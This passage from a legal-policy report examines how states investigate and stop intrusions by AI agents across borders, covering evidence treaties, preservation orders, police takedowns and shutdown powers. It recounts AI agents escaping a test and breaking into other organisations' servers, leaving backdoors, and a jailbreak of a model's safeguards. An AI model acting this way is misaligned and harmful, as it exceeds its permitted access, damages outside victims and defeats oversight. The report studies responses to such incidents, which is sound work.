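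Whether broad jurisdiction is reasonable also depends on the offences it covers. Governments are already discussing a protocol that would add offences to the UN Convention, with a meeting due in January 2027. *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?* (Anjum and Abdalla, 2026) describes a Chinese proposal to criminalise intentionally spreading false information with the help of AI. The proposal could also make companies liable for providing technical support, advertising or payment services if they "should have known" that criminals were using them. Russia's draft is broader and ends with a clause covering any other intentional, unlawful act online that does substantial harm.

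If states adopted these texts and combined them with the convention's optional grounds, a government could claim jurisdiction over a foreigner's AI-generated post because the post targeted the government or one of its citizens. A cloud company could face charges abroad under a standard close to negligence. Propp sees the January meeting as another opening for Russia's efforts to control information. The EU, Britain, Norway and New Zealand have asked for proof of a gap before anyone adds offences. Anjum and Abdalla point out that the convention is technology-neutral and can already cover crimes committed with AI.

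Computer intrusions are the easiest part of this debate, because nearly every country punishes them and the hacked machine is always in some country. If systems in fifteen states are hacked, all fifteen can have good claims to prosecute without threatening anyone's freedom of speech. More doubtful claims, based on a customer's inconvenience or a data centre's spare capacity, add little protection because a state with a stronger link nearly always exists.

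Accidental intrusions may be the exception. An American operator who foresaw that an agent might escape and accepted the risk may have committed an offence under German law but none at home. In that case the operator's home country is the haven, despite its detailed hacking laws and active prosecutors. A criminal trial would be possible only if the country of the hacked server read "in its territory" broadly.

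## Obtaining evidence held in another country

A prosecutor in Vienna may have the best claim to try an intrusion into an Austrian server but hold little of the evidence. The server's logs are in Austria, but the operator's instructions may be on a laptop in Warsaw, the account records in San Francisco and the rented machine in Dublin. Austrian police cannot search in those three cities without consent, so the prosecutor has to request the evidence, and some of it may be lost before anyone answers.

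### What to ask for, and how long it lasts

The records that identify an operator also serve as proof in court, and their holders keep them for very different lengths of time.

| Record | What it can prove | Usual holder | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions and settings | What the human asked for | Operator | Until the operator deletes them |
| Transcripts and tool logs | What the agent did, and its reasoning | Operator, including a developer that tests its own models | Depends on company policy |
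| Account and usage records | Who used the model, and when | Developer | Prompts and answers often 30 days for business customers, billing records for years |
| Cloud records | Who rented the machine, and where it was | Cloud company | Often 90 days for administrative actions, unless the customer stores them for longer |
| Relay traffic | Where the connection came from | Router's owner or internet provider | Sometimes only until the router restarts |
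| Victim's logs | What the intruder entered and took | Victim | Weeks to a year or more, depending on settings |

These retention periods can run out before anyone knows there is a case. The agents' edits to DseWiki became public two months after the last edit, so logs kept for 30 days would have covered none of the edits by then. Logs kept for 90 days would still have covered the busiest week, in mid-June, but would have started losing it ten days after the news.

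In a survey for Europol and Eurojust's *SIRIUS Electronic Evidence Situation Report 2025* (2026), 41 per cent of EU judges and prosecutors said that in 2024 they had asked a foreign provider for data that no longer existed. Another 43 per cent had made no requests to foreign providers, so about seven in ten of those who did had this problem. Most of them said the missing data delayed or seriously damaged the case.

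The EU has had no common rule on how long phone and internet companies must keep traffic data since 2014, when its Court of Justice struck down the old one. In April 2024 the court allowed member states to require internet providers to keep all customers' IP addresses for fighting crime, if the providers store them strictly apart from other personal data. Those records could help investigators trace an operator's home connection, but they would not include an agent's transcripts.

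### Asking the company directly

The quickest route is to ask the company that holds the data. Europol and Eurojust counted 303,289 such requests from EU authorities in their 2024 sample, about three and a half times as many as in 2018, and 76 per cent succeeded. But 82 per cent of the requests went to Google and Meta, which both have long experience of police requests. Judges and prosecutors most often complained that they could not tell how or where to send a request.

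American law allows providers to voluntarily give foreign police subscriber and traffic data but not the content of messages, according to the Cybercrime Convention Committee's *T-CY assessment report* (2014), a review by the parties to the Budapest Convention. Subscriber data identifies the customer, and traffic data shows when a connection took place and between which addresses.

The ban on disclosing content protects customers, and an AI company testing its own model is not a customer. It can therefore usually choose to hand over its test transcripts, although it may first have to remove material that belongs to others. Transcripts from the Hugging Face intrusion, for example, could contain stolen passwords and private code.

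Some countries object when foreign police contact their companies directly. In 2014 Austria told the committee that this infringed its sovereignty. By 2024, according to Europol and Eurojust, 14 of the 27 EU member states allowed their own authorities to make direct voluntary requests abroad, four did not, and nine had no rule. Twelve of the 14 accepted the results as evidence in court.

Police forces also help each other informally, and in 2014 they did so 10 to 50 times as often as states used formal procedures. Much of what they share is good enough to start an investigation but not to prove a case. Article 26 of the Budapest Convention also lets states send information without being asked. The United States reported doing this all the time, while France, Spain and the Netherlands reported rarely or never using the article. Sharing of this kind suits cases involving AI agents well, because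 a country with one hacked server can send its logs to whichever country is leading the investigation.

### Freezing data before it disappears

Article 35 of the Budapest Convention requires each party to keep a contact point available 24 hours a day, seven days a week. On a Saturday, an investigator in Vienna can go through the Austrian contact point to ask another country's contact point to have data preserved.

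Preservation means the holder must keep the data unchanged but does not yet have to give it to the police. Article 16 requires each party to be able to order this at home, for up to 90 days at a time, from anyone who holds the data, including companies that are not internet providers. Article 29 lets one party ask another to use this power. The data must then be preserved for at least 60 days, so that the requesting state has time to send a formal request, and preservation continues until the other state decides on that request. For hacking offences, a party cannot refuse to preserve data on the ground that the act would be lawful under its own law. A German prosecutor could therefore ask for OpenAI's records to be preserved before anyone settles whether an accidental intrusion is a crime in America.

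Under Article 30, if Brazil is preserving traffic data for Austria and finds that the connection passed through a provider in a third country, it must quickly disclose enough data to identify that provider and the path the connection took. Austria can then contact the third country before the logs there are deleted.

The treaty calls for quick action but sets no deadline in hours. In 2014 the committee found that contact points played too small a part in obtaining the evidence itself. Some could carry out a formal request, but others could only pass it on. Ireland, where many American technology companies have their European offices, is not a party to the convention and so has no duties under these articles.

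When another country asks the United States to freeze data, American authorities usually send the communications or computing provider a letter obliging it to keep records for 90 days, renewable for another 90. It is uncertain whether such a letter can cover an American laboratory's internal test logs, because Congress wrote the law behind it with customers' accounts in mind. A subpoena would be safer, but it needs either an American investigation or a formal request.

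### A formal request for mutual legal assistance

To get data that a company will not give up voluntarily, and to get it in a form that any court will accept, prosecutors normally use mutual legal assistance. A request from Vienna to San Francisco goes through roughly these steps:

1. The Austrian prosecutor describes the facts, the suspected offence and the data, and has the request translated.
2. Austria's justice ministry checks it and sends it to the US Department of Justice.
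3. American lawyers check that it meets American rules, often asking for more detail.
4. A federal prosecutor obtains a subpoena, court order or search warrant.
5. The company hands over the data, and the Department of Justice sends it to Austria.

The requested state can refuse if it regards the offence as political, or if helping would harm its sovereignty, security or public order. It may also require the act to be a crime under its own law. The committee also found that incomplete or overly broad requests and poor translations hindered cooperation, and that states turned down cases they considered minor or too burdensome.

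In 2014, requests for evidence normally appeared to take six to 24 months to answer, and investigators often gave up. There has been little sign of improvement since. The European Commission's *E-evidence* page gives an average of ten months. In the 2024 survey, 73 per cent of EU judges and prosecutors named slowness as one of their three main problems with countries outside the Union, and 37 per cent complained of partial replies. All EU countries except Ireland and Denmark can instead send each other a European Investigation Order, which takes up to 120 days.

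The formal route covers an AI company's internal test logs, because Article 31 applies to any data stored on a computer in the requested state. The logs may be easier to get than a customer's messages, because American law generally requires a warrant based on probable cause for the content of a customer's account, while a subpoena can be enough for a company's own records. A request for OpenAI's July transcripts would be slow mainly because of the queue and the checks.

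American prosecutors could shorten the wait by opening their own case, collecting the transcripts themselves and passing copies to Austria. The committee found that a domestic investigation can speed up sharing in this way.

### Reaching across the border with consent

Article 32 of the Budapest Convention allows police to access some data in another party's territory without asking its government. They may read anything open to the public, such as the pages that agents left on DseWiki. They may also use a computer in their own country to obtain private data if someone with lawful authority to disclose it gives lawful and voluntary consent.

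According to the committee's guidance on the article, internet providers normally cannot give this consent for their users' data, since they only hold it. Test logs are different because the laboratory owns them. If OpenAI agreed, a German prosecutor could download the July transcripts from a server in Virginia the same day under Article 32. Hugging Face could likewise show French police its own logs, wherever it stores them.

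Some governments oppose even this limited rule because it lets a company's consent replace their own, and they see data on their soil as theirs to control. EU Cyber Direct, an EU-backed project on cyber diplomacy, lists access by consent among India's reasons for staying out of the convention and notes that Russia shares the concern. Article 32 does not cover servers in either country.

### The FBI's download from Chelyabinsk

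The classic case of police searching a computer abroad without the other country's consent is the FBI's investigation of Ivanov and his companion Vasiliy Gorshkov. In November 2000, at the fake job interview in Seattle that preceded their arrests, the FBI asked both men to show what they could do. They connected to their own machines in Chelyabinsk, and software on the office computers recorded the passwords they typed.

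Agents then used the passwords to log in to the Russian machines and copy the files, without Russia's permission or an American warrant. They feared that associates in Russia would delete everything once news of the arrests got out, so they copied the files first and obtained a warrant before reading them. By American accounts, Russia had not answered an earlier request for help with Ivanov.

Gorshkov asked a federal judge in Seattle to exclude the evidence. In 2001 the judge refused, holding that the US Constitution's protection against unreasonable searches did not cover a Russian's computer in Russia. The judge added that even if the protection had applied, the copying would have been reasonable because the data might have been lost, and that Russian law did not bind the agents. A jury convicted Gorshkov, who received three years in prison.

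Russia's security service disagreed about whose law applied, and in 2002 it brought a criminal case against one of these agents, Michael Schuler.

The two positions can both be right. The American court was entitled to decide what evidence an American jury could see, but its decision did not give the FBI permission to act in Russia. As van Benthem and colleagues conclude, the internet has not fundamentally changed the international rules on jurisdiction, including the one against exercising power on foreign territory. Article 32 would not have helped the FBI either, because Russia was not a party and typing a password that someone else secretly records is not consent.

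Police will face the same temptation in cases involving AI agents. OpenAI's agents stored files on an outside service, and a victim's logs may well contain the key to such an account. A detective who used that key to log in to a server abroad would be doing what the FBI did, and the account might belong to an innocent customer whose key an agent had stolen. It would be safer to ask the account's owner for permission and have the host's country freeze the contents.

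### European production orders

Since 18 August 2026, the e-Evidence Regulation has allowed a judge or prosecutor in one EU country to order a provider in another to hand over data directly. It applies in every member state except Denmark (McCann FitzGerald, *E-Evidence Regulation*). EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2018)225* reproduces its rules.

A European Production Order gives the provider ten days to hand over data, or eight hours in an emergency, wherever in the world the data is stored. A European Preservation Order requires the provider to preserve data for 60 days, with one possible extension of 30, and for longer once the authorities confirm that a request for the data has been issued. That request can be an ordinary one for mutual legal assistance, so the data can be preserved while that slower procedure runs. Member states must be able to fine a provider up to 2 per cent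 of its worldwide turnover for ignoring an order.

Public prosecutors can order subscriber data themselves, for any offence. Orders for traffic or content data require a judge's approval and a more serious offence, which can include hacking. For these data, the prosecutor must also notify the country where the provider has its EU representative, unless both the offence and the person whose data is sought are connected with the prosecutor's own country. The notified state has ten days to object, for instance if the act is not an offence under its own law and is not in a listed category of serious crime.

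An emergency means an imminent threat to someone's life or safety, or to critical infrastructure on which people's safety depends. An agent that shuts down a hospital's systems would meet this test, but one that copies source code from 30 software companies over a weekend would not.

The regulation covers communications services, domain name services, and online services that let users contact each other or whose defining features include storing users' data. It clearly covers cloud companies and probably covers chatbots that keep their users' conversations. It is less clear whether it covers a service that only provides access to a model, with no lasting storage for the customer.

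Orders can reach only data relating to services offered in the EU, which excludes most internal tests. OpenAI's July exercise was an experiment, not a service sold in Europe. An Austrian order could therefore reach the account records of a criminal who used ChatGPT, but probably not the transcripts of OpenAI's own runaway agents.

If the laboratory stored its logs on rented machines, prosecutors may be able to get them from the cloud company, because cloud storage is a service offered in the EU. Orders normally go to whoever controls the data, but prosecutors can go straight to the company storing it if approaching the controller could damage the investigation. Nobody seems to have tested whether this covers an American customer's files, and an American cloud company would object that its own law forbids giving content to a foreign court. Salgado, Propp and Giacometti (2026), in *The EU's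 E-Evidence Legal Framework*, explain that a court must then weigh the two countries' interests.

The system is also new and incomplete. Each provider has to name an establishment or representative to receive orders, under national laws that member states should have passed by February 2026. ComplexDiscovery's *The EU's E-Evidence Framework Goes Live in August* (2026) reported that on 27 March the Commission began proceedings against 22 member states for failing to report that they had passed these laws. Houthoff's *The EU e-Evidence Regulation enters into force* (2026) reported that gaps remained in the Netherlands and many other countries on the day the rules took effect. Salgado and colleagues point out that a judge may not know where to send an order if the provider has not named a representative. Police also need training, since only 8 per cent of those Europol and Eurojust surveyed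 were very familiar with the new rules and 40 per cent did not know them at all.

### Treaties that would speed up requests beyond Europe

The Second Additional Protocol to the Budapest Convention would let an Austrian prosecutor send an order for subscriber data directly to a company in another participating country. If the company did not answer within 30 days, or any longer period set in the order, the prosecutor could turn to the company's government, on a separate timetable. The protocol also provides for emergency help through the contact network and for joint investigation teams, in which officers from several countries work on one case and share what they find.

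None of this is available yet. The Council of Europe's *Second Additional Protocol to the Cybercrime Convention* page listed 52 signatories and four ratifications in November 2026, and the protocol needs five ratifications to take effect. States can also attach conditions. Costa Rica, the fourth to ratify, requires a prosecutor or judicial authority to issue or supervise any order to a company there, according to Verdragenbank's *Second Additional Protocol to the Convention on Cybercrime*. Once the protocol is in force, its direct orders could be used to identify a customer but not to obtain the contents of a test log.

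The American CLOUD Act of 2018 requires American providers to produce data they control when an American court orders it, even if the data is stored abroad. It also allows the United States to sign agreements under which foreign authorities can order content directly from American providers. The agreement with Britain has been in force since October 2022 and the one with Australia since January 2024. A British judge normally gives the provider seven days to comply.

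Orders under these agreements must concern serious crime and may not target Americans, including companies incorporated in the United States. British police could probably use one to get the chats of a hacker in Leeds, but they could not use one to get OpenAI's own test logs, however serious the intrusion.

The EU has no such agreement. Its talks with the United States began in September 2019 and are still going on, according to the Council of the EU's *Better access to e-evidence to fight crime*. Until the talks succeed, European authorities depend on American companies to hand over data voluntarily or on mutual legal assistance, unless a European order can reach the data without breaking American law.

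The UN Convention against Cybercrime, which is years from taking effect, would extend a contact network, data preservation and formal assistance to countries outside the Budapest system. It would also cover electronic evidence of other serious crimes, meaning those punishable by at least four years in prison. Like the Budapest Convention, it would let states formally request internal test logs, but it has no equivalent of access by consent. *From Budapest to Hanoi* (Propp and Kennedy-Mayo, 2025) points to its sovereignty clause, which gives no state a right to perform another state's official functions on that other state's territory. Such clauses are common in UN crime treaties and carry symbolic weight for many governments.

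### When the company holding the logs is the suspect

The routes described so far work best when the company is a witness. If it is a suspect, voluntary disclosure lets it choose the evidence. A prosecutor should still accept what the company offers, but compare it with records the company does not control, such as the victim's logs and the cloud company's files. It also helps to ask on the first day for a digital fingerprint of the complete set of transcripts, a short code that would change if anyone altered a file. The prosecutor can then detect later edits, even if the company argues about disclosure for months.

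A request to preserve data warns the suspect, who may then delete it. The risk is small with a large company, because its lawyers will usually tell staff to delete nothing. Destroying evidence to obstruct a US federal investigation can bring up to 20 years in prison. The risk is much greater with an individual who keeps the data on a laptop, so the prosecutor should ask the other country to search the home and seize the laptop, without alerting the suspect beforehand.

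Companies have less protection than people against giving evidence that harms them. In the United States, a company cannot rely on the constitutional right against self-incrimination to withhold its records. In the EU, competition authorities can compel a company to hand over existing documents, but not to give answers that admit guilt. Employees can generally stay silent. Lawyers' advice is normally confidential, and this protection may cover much of an internal inquiry. It would usually not cover the agents' transcripts, because they existed before any lawyer saw them.

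Evidence is easier to get when the suspect has a local office. If OpenAI's agents had broken into a server in Munich, German police could search an OpenAI office in Germany under German law. But if a computer in that office can open files stored in America, the police face a less dramatic version of the FBI's problem in the Chelyabinsk case. Some countries let police copy whatever the computer can reach, at least until they know that the data is abroad, while others forbid copying anything stored outside the country.

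Outside contractors may also hold evidence. In Anthropic's incidents, Irregular supplied the test environment, so it may have its own copy of the connection records. If so, prosecutors can compare that copy with Anthropic's records, which is better than relying on either alone because the two companies have different interests.

### A weekend's intrusion against the deadlines

The invented agent broke into 30 organisations in twelve countries, using hijacked routers in three more. Suppose it ran from 6 p.m. on Friday 8 January 2027 until 6 p.m. on Sunday. Austria is one of the twelve countries, the United States is not, and the model's developer is American. An Austrian company found the break-in on Monday morning, and the prosecutor sent every request for evidence by 9 a.m., much faster than would happen in practice.

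| Route | Time allowed or usual | Date | Does it reach an AI company's internal test logs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary request | None fixed | Whenever the company chooses | Yes, if the company agrees |
| Budapest preservation | Quickly, no fixed deadline | Data frozen until at least 12 March | Yes under the treaty, doubtful under American practice |
| European order, emergency | 8 hours | 11 January, 5 p.m. | Probably not, except perhaps through a cloud company |
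| European order, ordinary | 10 days | 21 January | Probably not, except perhaps through a cloud company |
| Second Additional Protocol, if in force | 30 days | 10 February | No, customer identity only |
| European Investigation Order | Up to 120 days | 11 May | Yes, if the logs are in a participating country |
| Mutual legal assistance, average | 10 months | 11 November | Yes |
| Mutual legal assistance, slow | 24 months | January 2029 | Yes |

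The agent finished the intrusion 15 hours before the first request for evidence was sent. If the company had noticed at 9 a.m. on Saturday, an emergency order could have produced data by 5 p.m. that day, but every other binding deadline would still have fallen after the intrusion ended. Evidence rules can help convict the operator, but they work too slowly to stop an agent during an intrusion.

Lawmakers designed the faster routes for customers' data held by service providers, because investigators usually want a suspect's emails or account details. As the last column shows, only slow formal requests can reliably compel an AI laboratory to hand over records of its own experiments.

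The delays also add up if each request has to wait for the answer to the previous one. The Austrian server's logs lead to a hijacked router in Brazil, the router's traffic to a data centre in Ireland, and the account behind it to the developer in California, who can identify the operator in Warsaw. At an average of ten months each, formal requests to Brazil, Ireland and the United States would take two and a half years if made one after another. The same chain might take a few weeks if investigators used Article 30 for the router and a European order for the data centre's customer records, and the developer answered voluntarily. This would still depend on the router having kept traffic records.

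Agreeing on a lead country saves more work than any of the new deadlines. If Austria investigated alone, it would need help from 17 countries: the eleven others with victims, the three with routers, Poland, Ireland and the United States. It would send each one a request to freeze data and another to obtain it, making 34 requests. If all twelve victim countries investigated separately, they would send 408. If Poland took the lead and the twelve sent it their logs without waiting for a request, Poland would need to send only ten requests, two each to Ireland, the United States and the three router countries.

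### Objections to faster access

Mutual legal assistance is slow partly because officials and judges in two countries check each request. Critics of the European orders argue that sending demands directly to the provider weakens the check in the provider's country. The provider normally receives a certificate that doesn't explain why the order is considered necessary and proportionate, so it can hardly judge whether the order violates someone's rights. Authorities in the provider's country normally receive no notice of orders for subscriber data. When an authority is notified of an order, it can refuse on rights grounds only in exceptional situations, if there is specific evidence of a manifest breach. The issuing authority can also delay telling the person whose data it seeks.

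Defenders answer that a judge must approve any order for traffic or content data, and that people can challenge an order in the country that issued it. In an emergency, the data is handed over first and the other state has 96 hours to object. If it objects, the issuing authority must delete the data or restrict its use. These safeguards are serious, but investigators may have read the data before it is deleted, and the protection depends heavily on whether the issuing country's courts are independent.

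Fears about weak courts are stronger for the UN Convention, which any UN member can join. To join the Budapest Convention, a country outside the Council of Europe normally has to pass a review of its laws and win the unanimous consent of the parties. Propp and Kennedy-Mayo report that civil society groups and technology companies strongly criticised the UN text. In August 2024, Iran, supported by Russia, forced seven votes on removing human rights safeguards, but only about 20 countries backed each attempt. The safeguards stayed, including a clause against using the treaty to suppress free expression. States may also refuse to help when they have good grounds to think that a request aims to punish someone for their political opinions, but this protection depends on the government that receives the request choosing to use it.

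In cases involving AI agents, a reasonable compromise is to freeze the data quickly, without revealing it to the police, and give a judge time to examine the request for disclosure. Privacy objections are also weaker for a laboratory's test logs than for private emails because machines write most of the text, although the logs may include data stolen from real people.

Faster access can help the defence too. Under the EU regulation, a suspect or the suspect's lawyer can ask the authorities to issue an order, whereas generally only governments can use mutual legal assistance. An operator accused of planning an intrusion might need the developer's usage records to show that the agent chose the target without instructions, and the developer may keep those records for only 30 days.

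## Stopping a running agent and bringing its operator to court

Even the fastest binding order for evidence gives a company eight hours to comply, and most take weeks or months. If an agent is still inside a hospital's network, someone has to switch it off sooner, and foreign police can rarely do that.

### Who can switch an agent off

An agent needs a program to carry out its steps, a model to choose them, a machine to run on and a connection to its targets. Whoever controls one of these can usually stop the agent. Suppose the invented Hungarian operator in Poland rents the machine from a cloud company. The agent sends what it steals from the Austrian server to a .com web address, which the operator rents from a domain registrar, a company that sells and manages web addresses.

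| Who | What they can do | State that can order it | What gets round it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | End the program and cancel its passwords | Poland | The operator refuses, or has lost track of the copies |
| Developer | Close the account the agent uses to reach the model | United States | A new account, or a model the operator has downloaded |
| Cloud company | Suspend the rented machine | Ireland, and the company's home state | A machine rented elsewhere |
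| Domain registrar | Disable the web address | The registrar's home state, or the United States for any .com address | Another address, or a public website |

The operator is the best person to ask to stop a running agent, because nobody else knows how many copies are running. OpenAI's staff ended the July test from their own offices once they understood what was happening. A commercial model stays on machines the developer controls, so the developer can be nearly as effective by cutting off the agent's access to the model, which it needs to choose its next step. If the operator downloaded the model, the developer cannot cut off access.

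None of this removes what the agent has left on other people's machines. An agent can install ordinary programs that act as backdoors, and these keep working after the agent stops.

Companies can often suspend abusive customers without a court order because their contracts allow it. Anthropic closed the espionage group's accounts in 2025 on its own authority. A victim who can identify the cloud company from their own logs should therefore contact its abuse desk at the same time as the police.

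If a cloud company refuses to stop an agent, the law offers few ways to compel it. The Budapest Convention's round-the-clock contact points can have data preserved, but the company can do that and leave the agent running. Under Article 31, one party can ask another to search a computer and seize what it finds, which would stop the agent, but the convention sets no deadline for this. Ireland is not a party, so Austria would have to send it an ordinary request for legal assistance.

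### Acting on a machine in another country

A government that gets no answer can still act at home by having internet providers block the agent's traffic, seizing hijacked machines and warning likely victims. Without consent, its police may not access a computer in another country, just as they may not enter a building there.

Some national laws allow for cases where nobody knows which country a computer is in. Dutch police have had a statutory power to hack suspects' computers since 2019, and lawmakers accepted that officers may use it when they cannot find out where a computer is. Once they learn that it is in Brazil, for example, they need Brazil's agreement.

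International law also excuses some acts that would otherwise be unlawful. A state may take countermeasures, which are proportionate breaches of its own obligations, to make another state stop breaking the law. It may also plead necessity if it has no other way to protect an essential interest from grave and imminent danger. An agent shutting down the power supply might justify a plea of necessity, but one copying source code would not. Whichever justification the state uses, the system it acts against may belong to an innocent party, as the hijacked application on Modal did.

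The United States is preparing to go further by having private firms conduct cyber operations against foreign criminal groups under federal control. Just Security's *AI-Cyber Operations* describes the presidential memorandum, issued in the summer of 2026, that sets up this programme. Officials are to assume that a group is private unless the intelligence agencies can clearly connect it to a foreign government. The memorandum bars operations likely to kill or seriously injure anyone, or to amount to a use of force, but it does not rule out AI agents. A firm that used one with government backing could easily cause the kind of accident that OpenAI caused.

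### Three police operations

Police have disrupted malicious software across borders many times. The best-known operation targeted Emotet, a network of infected computers that criminals used to break into companies and then let other criminals in. In January 2021 authorities in eight countries, coordinated by Europol and Eurojust, took control of its servers (Eurojust, *World’s most dangerous malware EMOTET disrupted through global action*, 2021). British investigators and their partners had spent nearly two years mapping the network (National Crime Agency, *NCA in international takedown of notorious malware Emotet*, 2021).

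Each country's police acted on machines in their own territory under their own law. The Dutch police, who had two of the three main servers in their territory, used their legal power to hack. Police then replaced the Emotet malware on the servers with a harmless file. Infected computers around the world, including some in countries that had not taken part, downloaded the file as a routine update, and it removed Emotet that April. Other governments made little public protest, perhaps because the result was clearly welcome. By November, the criminals had rebuilt part of the network.

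The second operation involved one country and went much faster. Early in 2021 hackers exploited flaws in Microsoft Exchange, an email program that organisations run on their own servers, and left behind web shells, small scripts that let them return. American agencies published a warning on 10 March. Hundreds of the scripts were still in place at the end of the month, and on 13 April the FBI entered the servers, copied the scripts and deleted them without asking the owners. The Washington Times (2021) reported that a magistrate in Houston had approved this. Since 2016 American procedural rules have let one judge authorise remote searches of hacked computers in many parts of the country. The Justice Department described the operation as covering computers in the United States, and the warrant could not have given the FBI any authority in Canada. The FBI did not repair the flaws, so owners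 still had to fix them and check for other intruders.

In May 2024 police acted against several families of malware at once, arresting suspects, freezing money and taking down networks of infected machines. Eurojust's *Major operation to take down dangerous malware systems* (2024) identifies seven countries and describes the operation as a follow-up to the Emotet takedown.

| | Emotet, 2021 | Exchange servers, 2021 | Malware networks, 2024 |
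|---|---|---|---|
| Countries named | 8 | 1 | 7 |
| Legal basis | Each country's own police powers | One American search warrant | Each country's own police powers |
| Preparation | Nearly two years | 34 days after the public warning | No clear start, since it built on work from 2021 |

OpenAI's agents took 13 hours to get from their first command on a Hugging Face server to administrator-level control of several groups of machines. The FBI's 34 days were quick for police work but about 60 times as long.

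The comparison is a little unfair to the police. Emotet's owners were hiding, and the police had to strike everywhere at once to keep the network from moving. An agent that relies on a commercial model can be stopped at one point, because the model's developer can close the account within minutes of identifying it. An agent running a downloaded model on hijacked machines in ten countries would be much more like Emotet, and no police force has shown that it can stop such an agent in a weekend.

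### The June 2026 export directive

The quickest government shutdown of an AI system so far relied on trade law. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Fable 5 for general use and Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards, for a small group of security partners. On 12 June the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter ordering it to cut off every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign staff, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone within hours.

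Researchers at Amazon had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards, and the government had learned of it. According to Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said that the method could help someone build a working cyber weapon and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the method exposed only minor flaws that other public models could also find. It later added a filter that blocks the method more than 99 per cent of the time, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June.

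The letter's legal basis was new. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the letter relied on a power to impose interim controls on emerging technology and on a rule about foreign military intelligence. The military intelligence rule concerns particular countries, including China and Russia, but the letter covered foreigners from everywhere. The Commerce Department also had to treat the use of a model over the internet as an export, although it had concluded in opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to software was not one.

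Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* gives the main argument against the department's new position. Export rules restrict the release of technology, and a user who asks a question and reads the answer never sees the model's weights, the numbers that make it work. The department's best reply is that a rival can distill the model by asking it huge numbers of questions and training its own model on the answers. But the same rules do not treat giving a finished program to a foreigner in the United States as an export, although an expert could laboriously work out its source code. A customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June. The controls ended a week later, so the courts may never settle the question.

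The criticism of the process is harder to answer than the criticism of the legal theory. Anthropic said that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence. Jeffrey Kessler, head of the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told Congress that other departments had not reviewed the directive and did not need to, S&P Global (2026) reported. He also said that the government had made its own assessment of the risk. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the committee, complained about policy made in private letters to single companies. Center for Data Innovation's *How Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority* (2026) calls for written notice, a chance to respond and repair, fixed timelines and a right of appeal. It warns that companies will share less about their weaknesses if doing so leads to a recall. Rasser's *America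 Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (2026) objects that the government lacks proportionate tools.

If an agent is already inside someone's network, waiting for a hearing before shutting it down would defeat the purpose. Courts have long handled emergencies by issuing a temporary order at once and hearing the other side within days. Under that procedure, Anthropic would have had the evidence in writing and could have complained to a judge before the end of June.

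The directive did not break the rule against enforcing abroad, because the United States gave an order at home to an American company. Customers in Vienna and Tokyo still lost the service. *When AI Agents Attack* (Csernatoni and Pawlak, 2026) treats this as a warning to Europe that one government can abruptly change who has access to such models. Austria could not do the same. It could tell Anthropic to stop serving customers in Austria, but it has no means of reaching the machines in America.

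The directive is also a weak way to stop an intrusion because it controlled foreigners' access to a product. A ban on serving foreign customers would not have stopped OpenAI's July agents, which were an American company's experiment on its own systems.

### The bill for an AI kill switch

The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill in Congress, would give the government clearer power to slow or stop AI systems. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced it two days after OpenAI admitted its role in the Hugging Face intrusion. It would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to throttle, suspend or shut them down (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026). The Department of Homeland Security could order a slowdown or shutdown after an incident, and a company that defied an emergency order could have to pay $20 million a day.

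The bill was still in committee in late November. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that it covers only systems that cost more than 100 million dollars in computing to train and, if the company offers them to others, earned at least 500 million dollars the year before. It also excludes incidents during structured testing. The intrusion that prompted the bill came from a test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released, so the power would probably not have applied. The July agents finished their work on Hugging Face's systems in three days, while the bill would give companies 15 days to report an incident.

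Klonick (2026), in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*, thinks lawmakers are wrong to choose a kill switch as the remedy. A kill switch addresses a machine that is too powerful to contain, but Klonick thinks the evidence points to a company that turned off safeguards and built a poor container. Klonick would rather have compulsory incident reports, independent audits of testing and liability for harm to outsiders. Those measures would do more to prevent an escape, but someone still has to stop the agent when prevention fails, and a government with no power over internal tests can only ask the company to do so. Frazier and Klaassen (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, call it dangerously unclear who would use such a switch, what it would shut off and when that would be justified.

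### What the home state owes its neighbours

Whether the United States must have such a power depends partly on international law. Sovereignty is a state's exclusive authority over its own territory, and governments disagree about how it applies to computers. France and the African Union hold that a state can breach another's sovereignty just by entering its systems without permission. Britain has said since 2018 that no separate rule of this kind exists for computer networks. Under the British view, a foreign government that quietly deleted an agent's program from a machine in London might not violate sovereignty, though the limit on foreign police powers would still apply.

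These rules bind states, so a private operator whose agent enters an Austrian server may have committed a crime but has not broken international law. Austria can complain against the operator's home state only for failing to stop the agent.

Lawyers call the duty to do so due diligence. Its classic source is the *Corfu Channel* case of 1949, in which British warships hit mines in Albanian waters. The International Court of Justice held that a state must not knowingly let others use its territory for acts against the rights of other states. The court found no proof that Albania had laid the mines but concluded that Albania must have known about them and should have warned the ships.

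Governments are split over whether this duty covers cyber operations:

- France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan say that it does.
- The United States has said that it has not found enough state practice to support a general obligation. Britain, Israel and New Zealand have expressed similar doubts.

Scholars also disagree about the duty. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, an influential 2017 study of international law in cyberspace, accepts it where a state knows of an operation that seriously harms another state's rights, but says that states do not have to monitor their networks for such operations. Eric Jensen and Sean Watts, two American law professors, warned that the duty could make conflict more likely, because any state that failed to stop a hacker would become a lawful target for countermeasures. Just Security's *Governing AI Agents Globally* takes a broader view of the duty than the *Tallinn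 Manual*. It says that states arguably have to take care when they allow companies to develop and use agents on their territory, and that the duty protects foreign companies and individuals as well as foreign states.

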